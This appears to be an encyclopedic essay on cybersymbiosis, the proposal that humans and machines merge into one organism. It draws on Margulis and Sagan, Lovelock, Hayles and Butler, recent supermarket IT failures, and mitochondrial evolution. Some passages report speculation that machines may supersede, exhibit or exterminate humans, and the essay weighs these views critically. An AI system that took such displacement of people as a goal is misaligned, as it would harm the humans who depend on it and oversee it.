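# Cybersymbiosis: the proposal that humans and machines merge into one larger organism

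## What the proposal says

Cybersymbiosis is the idea that people and machines are growing together into one larger living system that both depend on and neither can leave. Its advocates compare this with the way free-living bacteria moved into other cells and over time became working parts of them, such as the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. The word, whose history includes the biologist Lynn Margulis and the writer Dorion Sagan, is rare. Most people who hold some version of the idea have their own name for it, such as "technosymbiosis" or the "planetary macro-organism".

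People in a Dutch city ordinarily depend on software to route food to them. One chain, Albert Heijn, has about 38 per cent of the country's supermarket trade, according to EFE's *Problema informático deja estanterías vacías y paraliza reparto de supermercado neerlandés* (2026). On Sunday 11 October 2026 its parent company, Ahold Delhaize, shut down its computer systems after finding unidentified traffic on its servers, and by Monday Dutch shops had empty shelves. The distribution centres had plenty of stock but could not work out where to send it, as The Brussels Times reported in *'A louse in a house'*, and the shops had no reserves because the chain delivers everything on the day. Staff sent goods out anyway, so one shop might get bananas but no other fruit, and another red peppers but no other colour. Online orders stopped for eleven days, and the company expects to lose €200–250 million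 in sales over the quarter, according to Perrin, Rhodes and Palmen's *Hacker-Angriff kostet Supermarkt-Riesen Ahold Millionen* (2026).

This may be no more than a company with a broken tool, since a carpenter whose saw breaks also has to stop work. It would be more if nobody could go back to doing the job without the tool, and the evidence from October is mixed. The group's Belgian shops switched to an alternative supply system, and a spokesperson said customers would barely have noticed. At Delhaize, the Belgian sister chain, shopkeepers went back to ordering through an older system, according to The Brussels Times' *Albert Heijn to resume online orders on Friday*. The shops could therefore manage without the failed system, though they seem to have relied on older software rather than paper records. It would also be more than tool use if shops, software and shoppers together kept themselves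 going and reproduced as a unit, the way an animal does, but nothing in the supermarket's troubles suggests that they do.

### Three claims

The proposal contains at least three claims, which need different evidence:

1. *Necessity.* Dealing with machines becomes a condition of life and stops being a choice.
2. *Organism.* People and machines together become an organism in its own right.
3. *Benefit.* The union is good for people, or at least safer than the alternatives.

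N. Katherine Hayles, a scholar of literature and technology, makes a strong version of the necessity claim in an essay on humans and computing. She writes that transport networks, food supply lines and electric grids are now "completely dependent" on computing. She adds that individual people can still reproduce without it, but human societies cannot reproduce themselves at scale. This makes her claim much easier to defend, because it is about whole societies living as they do now and not about any given person. Even so, "completely" seems a little strong, since Albert Heijn's shops stayed open and its tills worked in October. But a bad fortnight at one chain is weak evidence of what would happen in a country where every chain and the grid failed together.

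Needing a machine to survive does not make a person and the machine one organism. A patient on kidney dialysis cannot live without the machine, but nobody considers the two a new creature. An organism can also form from parts that are able to live separately. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn (1990) imagined people merging into "super-beings" through direct neural connections, much as single cells once united into complex bodies, but they expected that some people would decline. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is a rough biological precedent for this optional membership, since its cells feed separately while food lasts and gather into one crawling body when it runs out.

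A machine can also benefit its user without merging with them. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (Inga, Ruess and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hand drill that displays the angle and depth of the hole, which helps the user, who can still put the drill down. And an organism on which everyone depended might still be bad for the people in it. In *The Symbiotic Man*, de Rosnay (2000) is optimistic about a planetary macro-organism of humans, machines and networks, which he models on the body, whose cells must work together to keep us healthy. But a healthy body also routinely kills enormous numbers of its own cells, so the comparison leaves open how people would fare even if the whole were healthy.

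The claims are separable, but people still use one to argue for another. James Lovelock, who proposed that the Earth and its life regulate themselves as one system, argued in an article for Nautilus that humans and intelligent machines would not go to war because the machines would need organic life to keep the planet cool. He qualified this reassurance with the words "initially at least". His argument infers safety from the machines' need for living things, whereas the empty shelves are evidence of people's need for machines.

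### What biologists mean by symbiosis

A symbiosis can be harmful, although the word sounds friendly. As Inga and colleagues recount, the botanist Anton de Bary applied it in 1879 to two organisms of different species living together, a definition that doesn't require either to benefit. In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), Hayles describes the cattle egret, which perches on a cow's back and eats the bugs it finds there. The egret gets a meal and the cow loses some pests, so this is mutualism, a symbiosis in which both partners gain. A tick on the same cow is also a symbiont, but it takes blood and gives nothing back, which is parasitism.

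Engineers mostly use "symbiosis" in another sense. When the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider applied it to people working with computers in 1960, he meant a close union that benefits both. Inga and colleagues go further and reserve it for the highest form of collaboration between a person and a machine. So "people and AI live in symbiosis" can mean that the two live in close association, or that the association is going well. Someone who agrees with the sentence in the biologist's sense and then reasons from it in the engineer's sense has accepted that the association is beneficial without hearing an argument for it. Hayles says that her own term, "technosymbiosis", sounds mostly positive but includes the possibility of harm.

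Biologists also ask whether a partner could leave. An egret is a facultative partner because it feeds well enough away from cattle, and will follow a tractor for the insects that the wheels stir up. Most aphids are obligate partners of *Buchnera*, bacteria that live inside special cells in the aphid and make nutrients that plant sap lacks. Without the bacteria, the aphid grows badly and hardly reproduces, and *Buchnera* cannot live outside the aphid at all. The aphid is also the host, meaning the partner that contains the other and supplies its surroundings.

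The necessity claim is that people are changing from facultative partners of machines, which can live without them, into obligate partners, which cannot. But obligate dependence can be one-sided, as with ticks, which depend on cattle that can live without them. Evidence that people need machines therefore doesn't show that machines need people, and a claim of mutual dependence requires evidence for both.

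The organism claim draws on another biological concept, the superorganism, which is a group of organisms so integrated that it acts, or observers say it acts, as one. An ant colony is the usual example. The queen lays the eggs, the workers forage, defend the nest and mostly leave no offspring, and a worker does not survive long alone. The ants in a colony belong to one species, and the egret and the cow are both alive, but machines are not organisms on any ordinary view, so both "symbiosis" and "superorganism" have to be used more loosely to include them. Inga and colleagues acknowledge that human–machine symbiosis only partly mimics the biological kind, since the close association may last no longer than a task. The organism claim also requires much more than close association. In one demanding version, which the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider for humans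 and AI, the combination would reproduce and evolve as a single unit.

### Feedback and the cyborg

The "cyber" in cybersymbiosis comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener set out in 1948. A thermostat, the simplest case, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. It then measures the room again and repeats the cycle. This is called feedback, because the result of one action becomes the input to the next. Bodies use the same kind of loop to keep their temperature and blood pressure steady, which physiologists call homeostasis. This likeness first made it reasonable to describe animals and machines in the same terms.

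A feedback loop works towards whatever target it is given, including a harmful one. On the night after Ahold Delhaize shut down its systems, attackers took over refrigeration controls in French supermarkets made by the Danish company Danfoss. (Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026) treats the two incidents as separate.) The attackers forced continuous defrosting and set temperatures as high as 50 °C, according to El Comercio's *Productos malogrados y un error de seguridad*, and about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets were affected. The retailer Coopérative U said that staff in most of its 80 affected shops reacted in time to keep the food cold. They could do so because they were not part of the feedback loop. The shops had put their refrigeration online so that people could monitor temperatures remotely and step in quickly, but the same connection let the attackers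 change the settings.

In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960), two researchers at a New York psychiatric hospital, proposed putting loops like this inside the human body. They thought it was better to change the astronaut's body than to keep him alive in a sealed cabin. They compared a man who takes his atmosphere with him to a fish that carries a little water along to live on land, and warned that "the bubble all too easily bursts". In their example, a sensor measures the astronaut's blood pressure, a device compares it with a reference value suited to space, and the difference determines how much of a corrective drug an implanted pump releases. Such pumps already existed. The article has a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one under its skin, and some capsules could already deliver a drug slowly for 200 days. But nobody knew the best blood pressure for space, as Clynes and Kline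 acknowledge, so the device had no reference value to use.

They named the result a cyborg, from "cybernetic organism", and defined it as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". This means an organism with artificial parts tied into its own regulation, so that they work without its attention. The purpose of the design was to free the astronaut to explore and think. If he had to keep checking and adjusting things merely to stay alive, he would become "a slave to the machine".

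A cyborg in this sense is a single person with an altered body. If surgeons remove the pump, a human being remains, and his children will not be born with one. The device is part of the person, whereas in a merged larger organism the person is part of a network of other people and machines. Either arrangement can exist without the other. A million people with implanted pumps do not add up to a superorganism, and Albert Heijn's customers take part in a very large system of people and machines without needing implants. Turchin and Joslyn's super-beings would need both the altered bodies and the larger whole. Lovelock uses "cyborgs" differently, to mean the intelligent machines he expects to descend from the systems that people have built.

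### Two senses of autonomy

People who argue over whether the merger would take away our autonomy can easily misunderstand each other, because the word has two meanings here. Biological autonomy is a unit's ability to live and reproduce outside the larger whole. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to form aims, act on them and refuse an arrangement. A person can have either without the other. A woman with type 1 diabetes cannot live long outside a society that manufactures insulin, but within it she may run her life as she likes. A healthy prisoner could live outside the prison but is not free to leave. Much of the dispute is about whether people who lost their biological autonomy by merging with machines would lose their personal autonomy as well.

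Hayles thinks that close dependence and individual action are compatible. In her interview with The Good Robot, she grants that gut bacteria may influence what people decide, but says that people still decide, as do porpoises and parrots. She argues that denying this would mean rewriting the theory of evolution, which needs individuals that strive to survive and reproduce. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an individual is nothing more than its relationships. It is a weaker reply to someone worried about the power to refuse, because a parrot that cannot leave its cage still acts as an individual.

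The astronaut's pump shows how dependence could reach that power. Clynes and Kline expected that someone on a long voyage might have a psychotic episode, deny that anything was wrong and refuse medication. They therefore wanted a crewmate, or controllers on Earth, to be able to trigger the drug without his consent. They also say that an astronaut in extreme pain should be able to choose unconsciousness for himself. The two cases use similar technology but differ in who can trigger it. There may be good medical reasons for overriding a man in psychosis, but the device in his body makes him easy to override, and it would work as well on a man who was merely disobedient.

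Inga and colleagues want people and machines to share control, with neither in permanent command, and say the human should keep the ability to switch the system off completely. How much protection that gives depends on what happens once the system is off. Ahold Delhaize was able to shut down its own systems in October because other chains hold more than 60 per cent of the Dutch market, its Belgian shops had another way to get supplies, and analysts judged the trouble temporary. A society that could feed itself only while the machines were running could not, in practice, switch them off.

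## Margulis and Sagan: people as parts of machine life

In *Gaia and the Evolution of Machines*, a 1987 article in Whole Earth Review, Lynn Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan wrote that a human being may be thought of as an "obligate technobe", a weak body that depends entirely on machines for its grain, meat, fuel and communications. Margulis had made her reputation by arguing that mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, which most biologists had accepted by then. A year earlier, she and Sagan had published *Microcosmos*, a history of life that centers on microbes and ends by speculating about the future.

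Margulis and Sagan's 1987 article contains most of the idea of cybersymbiosis, but not the word. They argue that machines belong to the Earth's living system, that machines reproduce through people, and that people now need them. They also suspect that the machines will matter more than the people in the end. People connect the word "cybersymbiosis" with Margulis and Sagan, and it would suit the last pages of *Microcosmos*, but its first use and original definition are uncertain.

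### Machines in the living system

Margulis and Sagan start from Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things keep the temperature, oxygen and alkalinity of the lower atmosphere within narrow limits. They add that machines are also part of this regulation. To explain how a tractor could be part of a living system, they use the term "autopoiesis", which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined for the way a living thing continually makes and maintains itself. A cell, for example, replaces its molecules and repairs its membrane while remaining recognisably the same cell. Margulis and Sagan point out that a man maintains himself and his fresh corpse does not, though the two have nearly the same composition.

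A machine on its own fails this test, and they say so. Their claim is that a machine with people tending it belongs to a larger system that passes. They give the example of the Viking landers, which NASA launched to Mars in 1975. While a lander exchanged signals with Earth it was part of an autopoietic system, and when the link ended it became a "fossil". (They blame a funding cut. In fact Viking 1, the last to fall silent, did so in November 1982 after its controllers sent it a faulty command.)

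If a radio link is enough to make something part of the living Earth, then a coffee cup that somebody washes every day is part of it too. People and machines could therefore both belong to the living Earth without forming an organism in any stricter sense. Margulis and Sagan also suggest that living things are so interconnected that Gaia may be the smallest autopoietic system. In that case people aren't autopoietic either, which removes the difference Margulis and Sagan have just drawn between people and machines. Yet they say on the same page that single bacterial cells are autopoietic, and they don't reconcile the two statements.

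The article acknowledges that the Gaia hypothesis was in dispute. The biologist W. F. Doolittle found no mechanism by which the Earth could regulate itself. Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection could not have produced a self-regulating planet, because the Earth had never competed for survival with Mars or Venus. Margulis and Sagan reply that they ask for belief in Gaia only so far as it is needed "to replace outmoded thought styles". This is a reason to encourage belief in Gaia, but not much of a reason to think the hypothesis is true. In 1987 Margulis and Sagan described the biosphere as amounting to a living organism, but in *Symbiotic Planet* (1998) Margulis wrote that Gaia is not an organism and emerges from interactions among many organisms.

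How literally Margulis and Sagan mean their claims about machines is hard to tell. In *Four Billion Years of Microbial Evolution*, a review of *Microcosmos*, Yee (1997) found the book's emphasis on microbes hyperbolic at times. Yee saw a near-admission of this in the preface to the new edition, which explained the emphasis as a way to counter ecological arrogance. Margulis and Sagan may have overstated some of their claims about machines for the same purpose.

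### How a tractor reproduces

"Machines reproduce," Margulis and Sagan write, using the word in a broad sense. They say that only DNA and RNA copy themselves directly. Anything else, whether a boy, an elephant or a branch of McDonald's, needs much intermediate work before there are two. Tractors and harvesters produce food, the food supports more people, and some of those people become agricultural engineers who design, build and sell more tractors. A tractor therefore reproduces through farmers and engineers, much as a virus reproduces through a cell.

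They also compare machines with beehives, which contain no DNA but still multiply wherever there are bees. This comparison is weaker because bees build from their own inherited behaviour, so a dent in one hive is not passed on to the next. If an engineer improves a gearbox, though, later tractors inherit the improvement through drawings and imitation, and the improved model may outsell the old one. Machine designs therefore vary, get passed on and undergo a kind of selection, which supports the claim in the article's title that machines evolve. But people do the copying and most of the choosing. Recipes evolve in roughly the same way without cooks becoming parts of them, so this kind of evolution does not show that people are parts of machines.

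The evidence for dependence is mixed. Margulis and Sagan write that civilisation "as we know it" can no longer survive without machines, which is hard to deny and close to what Hayles says about whole societies. They also claim that people with machines have a great selective advantage over people without them, citing how fast poorer countries are trying to catch up with richer ones. This shows that people want machines, but a selective advantage in Darwin's sense means leaving more descendants, and birth rates have generally fallen as countries industrialised. Farm machinery has helped to feed a much larger population, but it doesn't follow that the people who own the most of it have more children than others.

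The article is also unclear about which partner contains the other. Margulis and Sagan describe machines as the "organelles" of a technological society, which makes machines the small working parts and society the host. Elsewhere they say that people depend on "machine organization" much as the cells of a body depend on its anatomy and physiology, which makes people the small parts. The difference matters for predicting what happens next, because a body constantly replaces its cells and they cannot replace it. Margulis and Sagan never choose between the two pictures, but their forecast fits the second better, because in it machines evolve and people are "an integral part of their evolutionary mechanism".

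### What happens to the people

Margulis and Sagan do not think machines will always need people as much as they do now. They write that people may program machines to reproduce more independently, and that machines already change form faster than any animal and survive in places that would kill us. They expect people to last long enough to "govern the transition" from an organic biosphere to a technological one, but don't say what people would do after that. In their view, if humanity avoids nuclear war and spreads into space, the result will be a victory for the biosphere but not necessarily for humanity. They think settling the galaxy might take as little as a hundred years.

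*Microcosmos* is more hopeful about living together. In it, Margulis and Sagan write, "Life did not take over the globe by combat, but by networking." Vázquez Espí (2000), in *Microcosmos*, reprints passages from the Spanish edition, which Margulis and Sagan revised. One passage describes the ancestors of mitochondria as cruel bacteria that invaded and killed their prey, then became peaceful lodgers that supplied energy in return for housing. On this account, destructive species come and go while cooperation increases. The mitochondrion shows that a killer can become a partner, but not how often this happens, because we can only study the invasions that ended well enough to leave descendants.

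Margulis and Sagan conclude from the story that people are still at a "parasitic" stage and will have to share with other beings if they want to last. By other beings they mean other species here, such as those of the Amazon, and they bring in machines less directly. They say that humans are "incubating" forms of organisation that will end up larger and richer than themselves, and that cities and electronic networks may already have begun to form a circuit that surpasses thought. They think we would be no more likely to notice this than the parts of a brain cell are to understand consciousness. That may be true, but then our failure to notice a larger organism is no evidence either way about whether we are in one. The same edition contains a warning that extrapolating present trends produces a caricature of the present, which is a good objection to the hundred-year galaxy.

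People might persist in a changed form. According to Makery's *Roscoffensis I/O on exploring our becoming Homo Photosyntheticus* (2024), the "speculative pages" of *Microcosmos* describe a future *Homo photosyntheticus*, modelled on a small green flatworm from the coast of Brittany. The worm swallows algae without digesting them, keeps them in its tissues and lives on the sugars they make from sunlight. Humans who did the same would be hosts, and would still be recognisable as people. The comparison with organelles implies a more drastic change, because mitochondria can no longer live alone and survive only as specialised parts of larger cells. People who became organelles of machine life might keep whatever abilities the machines lacked and lose the rest, and few of us would have this kind of survival in mind if we said we hoped humanity would survive.

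Margulis was right about mitochondria, but that doesn't mean she was right about machines. In Edge's *Lynn Margulis 1938-2011*, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne accuses her of "Big Idea Syndrome", meaning that after being correct about organelles she thought she was correct about everything else. He was criticizing her attacks on mainstream evolutionary theory, not her writing on technology. The warning still applies, since the earlier theory's success is a large part of the later comparison's appeal.

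Sagan went further in *Biospheres*, a book about sealed artificial habitats. According to Phil Shannon's hostile review in Green Left, Sagan suggests that the Earth is using people to build these habitats as its "reproductive organs", and that pollution and the loss of species may be a normal stage of its growth. Shannon objects that on this view nobody needs to worry about the extinction of the elephant. He identifies a real problem with judging events by the health of the whole, since almost any harm to the parts, including people, can then be explained as normal growth.

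### Butler's horses

The 1987 article closes with a quotation from the English novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would "treat us kindly", as we treat our horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, because they would depend on us as we depend on animals. Butler counts our use of meat among the benefits that animals receive from us. Margulis and Sagan call the passage satire and say that "we can only hope" it does not turn out to be true. They never argue that machines will look after people because machines need them.

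Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote it, in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name "Cellarius". He argued that machines could not simply kill and eat us, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, and that their reproduction would always remain in human hands. The argument is reassuring only if that last claim is true. Butler himself doesn't seem to have been reassured, since the letter ends by calling for immediate war on the machines.

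Samuel Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machines, and he summarises "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the country to do so. "The Book of the Machines" considers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. It answers that red clover needs the bumblebee to fertilise it, and nobody says that red clover has no reproductive system. This is a better comparison than the beehive, because the bee and the clover are separate organisms with separate interests. But clover seeds carry the plant's own hereditary information and the bee only moves pollen between flowers, whereas an engineer supplies the next machine's entire design.

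The treatise also makes an early form of the necessity claim, that people would be extinct within six weeks if they lost every machine, down to their knives and clothes, along with the knowledge of how to make more. Butler reaches this conclusion partly by counting a knife as a machine. By that definition, people have been obligate partners of machines since the Stone Age, so their dependence alone doesn't show that something new is happening. The change is in how much of the machinery one person could replace, since a villager could make another knife but no shopkeeper could rebuild Albert Heijn's distribution software.

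The treatise warns that people will become parasites on the machines, like an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". It accepts that people and machines already need each other, and concludes that people should destroy every machine they can spare before the dependence gets worse. After a civil war, the Erewhonians do so. They get rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they settle on after a long quarrel over whether to save a kind of mangle that washerwomen used. The quarrel is funny, but it also illustrates the practical difficulty that somebody relies on every machine they might destroy.

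A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and people differ from other animals mainly in having some limbs that are detached from their bodies. On this view, nobody needs to fear machines any more than their own hands. This is close to Clynes and Kline's cyborg, a single person with added parts, except that these parts come off. The argument works for spades but less well for anything that acts when its owner isn't using it. It also leaves open whose limb a machine is. The writer himself observes that a rich man who can order a special train has a more powerful body than a poor man who can't, but that gives the poor man no reason to feel that the train is part of him.

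The horse comparison can now be checked against what happened to horses. Around 1920 the United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules, which people fed, bred and doctored because farms and cities could not run without them. Then tractors and lorries took over the work, with much of it going to the tractors that Margulis and Sagan describe as breeding through farmers. By 1960 about 3 million horses and mules were left. Many of those had pleasant lives, but the population had stayed large only because people needed the animals' work.

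### Lovelock and the cool Earth

Lovelock took the opposite view of the machines' needs in *Novacene*, published in 2019 when he was 99. He expected intelligent machines to design and build themselves, think perhaps 10,000 times faster than we do, and replace humans as the "understanders" of the cosmos, as he calls them in Nautilus.

Lovelock argued that electronic beings would still need living things. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and living things offset some of this, chiefly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Without them, the Earth would warm. Electronic beings might tolerate more heat than flesh does, but Lovelock thought that above about 50 °C an ocean planet would become too corrosive for them as well. The machines would therefore depend on living things to keep the Earth at a temperature that suits both.

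If Lovelock is right about the temperature, the machines would need a cool planet, and living things are one way to keep it cool. A civilisation of fast-thinking machines might find other ways, such as shading the Earth from space, and Lovelock allows for this when he writes "initially at least". The machines might also leave Earth, as Margulis and Sagan's admiration for the Viking landers suggests. Plants, algae and other microbes take up the carbon dioxide, while people contribute very little to cooling the planet and at present do a good deal to heat it. A machine that reasoned as Lovelock hopes would therefore have reason to protect the forests and the plankton, but no clear reason to protect people.

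Lovelock seems to have partly recognized this, because he does not cast people as partners. In Nautilus he imagines a peaceful retirement for them, and suggests that the new beings might exhibit live humans much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. Being 10,000 times faster than us, they would find us about as lively as we find a shrub. Kew's gardeners take excellent care of their plants, but they also decide which ones to grow, and the new beings could have the same power over people.

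### Hayles's technosymbiosis

Hayles introduced "technosymbiosis" in a chapter for the collection *Feminist AI* (2023) and developed it in her book *Bacteria to AI* (2025). She describes people and machines as now forming a "cognitive assemblage", a changing network of people, other living things and computing devices through which information passes and acquires meaning. Her claim is the most modest among these authors because she doesn't say that people and machines are becoming an organism.

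In an earlier book, *Unthought* (2017), Hayles uses the traffic control system in Los Angeles as an example. Sensors in the roads detect cars, software adjusts the traffic lights, operators watch the results and sometimes step in, and drivers respond to what they see. Hayles counts the software as a participant because she defines cognition as interpreting information in a context that connects it with meaning, which does not require consciousness. Bacteria do this when they swim towards food, and on her account computers do it too. Agency in the assemblage is therefore shared, though not equally, and drivers keep some of it even when the lights constrain them.

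Hayles's idea of an assemblage avoids several of the difficulties in Margulis and Sagan's version. An assemblage does not have to maintain itself like a cell or reproduce like an animal, so Hayles does not have to stretch the meaning of "maintain" or "reproduce" to include a tractor. But her claim is also weaker. People and computers could share in decisions even if either could leave the arrangement, so Hayles has to argue separately, from food supply and electric grids, that societies no longer can.

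She calls Lovelock's hope "wistful", and thinks that machines able to design themselves would be more likely to exterminate people than to seek them out as partners. She uses "symbiosis" to describe a relationship that exists now, including its harms. Computers currently need people to build, power and repair them, but she does not infer that they would keep people once they could do these things themselves.

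Her pessimism needs a separate argument. If machines stopped needing people, they would lose one reason to keep them, but that alone would not give them a reason to kill anybody. We do not need most species of beetle, and we bear them no ill will. But we have wiped out many species without ill will, mostly by taking the land they lived on. Whether people would be safe among machines that did not need them depends on what the machines were trying to do and how much room it took.

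## How bacteria became organelles, and what the comparison shows

Mitochondria, the former bacteria in our cells, make ATP, the molecule that carries energy to wherever the cell needs it. They are the best-known example of both endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside the cells or body of another, and symbiogenesis, in which a permanent merger produces a new kind of organism. Whether they are a good model for people and machines depends on what happened to the bacteria.

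### From bacterium to organelle

About two billion years ago, according to *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, a bacterium came to live inside a cell related to the archaea, microbes that look much like bacteria but have a separate ancestry. This seems to have happened only once, and all animals, plants and fungi descend from the resulting cell. Biologists disagree about whether the bacterium forced its way in or the host cell swallowed it. They know more about the later steps, partly because younger partnerships are still going through some of them.

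Once together, the two cells exchanged products. Today a mitochondrion takes in oxygen and partly broken-down food and releases ATP, but the first exchange may have been different.

The bacterium then began to lose genes. A bacterium living alone needs genes for making its own building blocks, but inside a host that supplies them, a mutation that ruins one of these genes does no harm. Natural selection therefore no longer removes such mutations, and the gene eventually disappears. The host has to make up for whatever the bacterium can no longer do, which makes the next loss harmless too. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) calls the host's growing dependence on a declining partner an "evolutionary rabbit hole".

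Other genes moved to the host when pieces of the bacterium's DNA sometimes ended up in the nucleus, where the host keeps its own DNA. According to *The draft nuclear genome sequence and predicted mitochondrial proteome of Andalucia godoyi* (2020), a gene that lands there becomes active only when it acquires the control signals that nuclear genes use. The host can then make the gene's protein itself, and the bacterium's copy becomes redundant.

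A protein that the host makes still has to get into the bacterium. This was probably a major hurdle, because the machinery bacteria use to move proteins out cannot simply run in reverse, as Sørensen and colleagues point out. Mitochondria have elaborate channels through both membranes, and most proteins that pass through them carry a tag at one end that works like an address label. Most biologists use protein import to distinguish an organelle from a bacterium that lives in a cell. A bacterium that needs hundreds of its host's proteins could not live outside the host, whereas one that takes only nutrients could, in theory, survive there on the right diet.

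The host also gained control over the symbiont's division. In some single-celled hosts that contain just one symbiont, the symbiont divides shortly before the cell does, so each daughter cell gets one. Human cells contain hundreds or thousands of mitochondria, which do not all divide when the cell does. But none can copy its own DNA or split in two without proteins from the host.

Human mitochondrial DNA has 37 genes, according to *MtDNA deletions and aging* (2024). Only 13 of them encode proteins, and the other 24 encode RNA that helps to build those proteins. *Mitochondrial Proteomes in Neural Cells* (2023) reports that the MitoCarta3.0 inventory lists 1,136 proteins in human mitochondria. About 99 per cent of these proteins are therefore encoded by genes outside the mitochondria. Even the most gene-rich mitochondria known encode only 66 proteins, while *Caulobacter crescentus*, a free-living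 bacterium from the same broad group as the mitochondrion's ancestor, has roughly 3,700 protein genes.

The host took over storage of the bacterium's genes and also contributed proteins of its own. Only 10–20 per cent of mitochondrial proteins clearly resemble those of that bacterial group. Some of the rest may have changed beyond recognition, but many come from the host or from other bacteria. Most of a mitochondrion's proteins may therefore never have belonged to the original bacterium.

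### Partner, parasite or prey

In the Node's *The Next Great Symbiosis* (2025), the molecular geneticist Gene Levinson describes the merger that turned bacteria into organelles as "a negotiated partnership" and denies that it was a master-slave relationship. Biologists still argue over this and other accounts of the merger. Levinson calls his own work with AI "CognitoSymbiosis" and wants AI to power human thought as "a new cognitive organelle".

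In Margulis's theory, both partners gained. The host could not use oxygen, which was probably toxic to it, while the bacterium could remove oxygen and use it to produce energy. In the rival hydrogen hypothesis, the host lived on hydrogen that the bacterium gave off as waste, so each partner had to give up little for the other. *Bacteria–organelle communication in physiology and disease* (2024) describes both theories.

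The bacterium may instead have been a parasite. *Phylogenomic Reconstruction Indicates Mitochondrial Ancestor Was an Energy Parasite* (2014) works out which genes the ancestor probably had by comparing its living relatives. It gives a 0.93 probability that the ancestor had a protein that the human pathogens *Rickettsia* and *Chlamydia* use to take ATP from the cells they infect. If that is right, energy at first flowed into the future mitochondrion, not out of it. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because some free-living bacteria have distant relatives of the protein.

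The host may instead have been a predator. *Origin of the cell nucleus, mitosis and sex* (2010) describes the "enslavement" of a bacterium by a cell that regularly ate other cells. Together, such cells swallow billions of others every day, whereas nobody has shown a free-living bacterium taking in a foreign cell and keeping it as a symbiont. *Organellar Evolution* (2022) combines the last two accounts, proposing that mitochondria descend from an invading parasite and chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants, from prey that resisted digestion. On this view, neither merger happened because it benefited the host.

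The question is hard to settle because the unmerged host has left no known descendants. Zachar and Szathmáry (2017), in *Breath-giving cooperation*, note that every known organism with a cell nucleus either has mitochondria or descends from ancestors that did. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* (2020) points out that even parasitism often develops into mutual benefit, so the usefulness of mitochondria today is weak evidence of how they started.

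Levinson could still be right that the merger initially benefited both sides. But that would not have protected the bacterium's independence. It lost genes because life inside the host was sheltered, and shelter has this effect whether or not the relationship benefits both sides.

### Buchnera and the nitroplast

*Buchnera*, the aphids' obligate bacterial partner, has lived in them for more than 100 million years and has only 400 to 600 genes left, according to *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer* (2009). Biologists looked for signs that it was turning into an organelle and found few. In *Bacterial Genes in the Aphid Genome*, Nikoh, McCutcheon and colleagues (2010) found no working gene that had moved from *Buchnera* to the aphid. The aphid has a dozen genes from other bacteria, and one of them makes a protein that enters *Buchnera*. Sørensen and colleagues list no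 other protein that does this, but there may be more, since the broadest survey detected only 1,940 of the aphid's 34,616 predicted proteins.

*Buchnera* may still be merging with its host, but after 100 million years the process may also have stopped. Two organisms can evidently depend on each other for survival without one becoming an organelle.

A long partnership does not guarantee a symbiont its place either. Many weevils carry a bacterium called *Nardonella*, which has around 200 protein genes left and does little except make tyrosine, an ingredient of the beetle's hard shell. Sørensen and colleagues report that in cereal weevils, a different bacterium replaced *Nardonella* about 20 million years ago, after the partnership had lasted tens of millions of years.

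The newest organelle on the list is the nitroplast, which Coale and colleagues reported in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024). It lives in *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, a single-celled alga, and fixes nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into ammonia that living things can use. Biologists had thought only bacteria and archaea could do this. The nitroplast descends from a photosynthetic bacterium that has evolved together with its host for about 91 million years. It has lost the genes for photosynthesis, so the alga feeds it carbon compounds and receives nitrogen in return. Each cell has one nitroplast, which divides in coordination with the cell.

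To find out whether the nitroplast was an organelle, the researchers isolated it and identified its proteins. The alga's genes encoded more than 350 of them, and many of these filled gaps left by genes the bacterium had lost. Oliver Caspari, a molecular biologist who did not take part in the work, told Buehler of Science News that protein import was "really the smoking gun".

Later work has largely supported the claim. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* (2024) found that two related lineages lack the same genes, which suggests that they are also nitroplasts or are becoming them. In *Living together*, a review from April 2026, Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek accept the nitroplast as the fourth organelle produced by this kind of merger. The other three are mitochondria, chloroplasts and the photosynthetic bodies of an amoeba called *Paulinella*.

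Unlike with the mitochondrion, researchers have found no genes that moved from the nitroplast to the alga's nucleus. The nitrogen-fixing "diazoplasts" in some diatoms, another kind of alga, are harder to classify as organelles. The diatoms inherit them and keep them permanently, but Sørensen and colleagues cite only six host proteins that gather in them, and it is unclear whether these get all the way inside. *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) uses diazoplasts to challenge the idea that a stable merger requires gene transfer and protein import. If it is right, a merger could become permanent without the host taking over most of its partner's genes, and the mitochondrion would be a less reliable guide to how other mergers go.

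The partners also differ in their ability to live without each other. When researchers supply nitrogen compounds in the laboratory, the alga can lose its nitroplast and survive. A few hosts live without mitochondria. The oxymonads, a group of single-celled organisms, have none, although *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* (2026) supports the view that their ancestors had them. But nobody has found a mitochondrion that went back to living alone.

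### Conflict inside the merged cell

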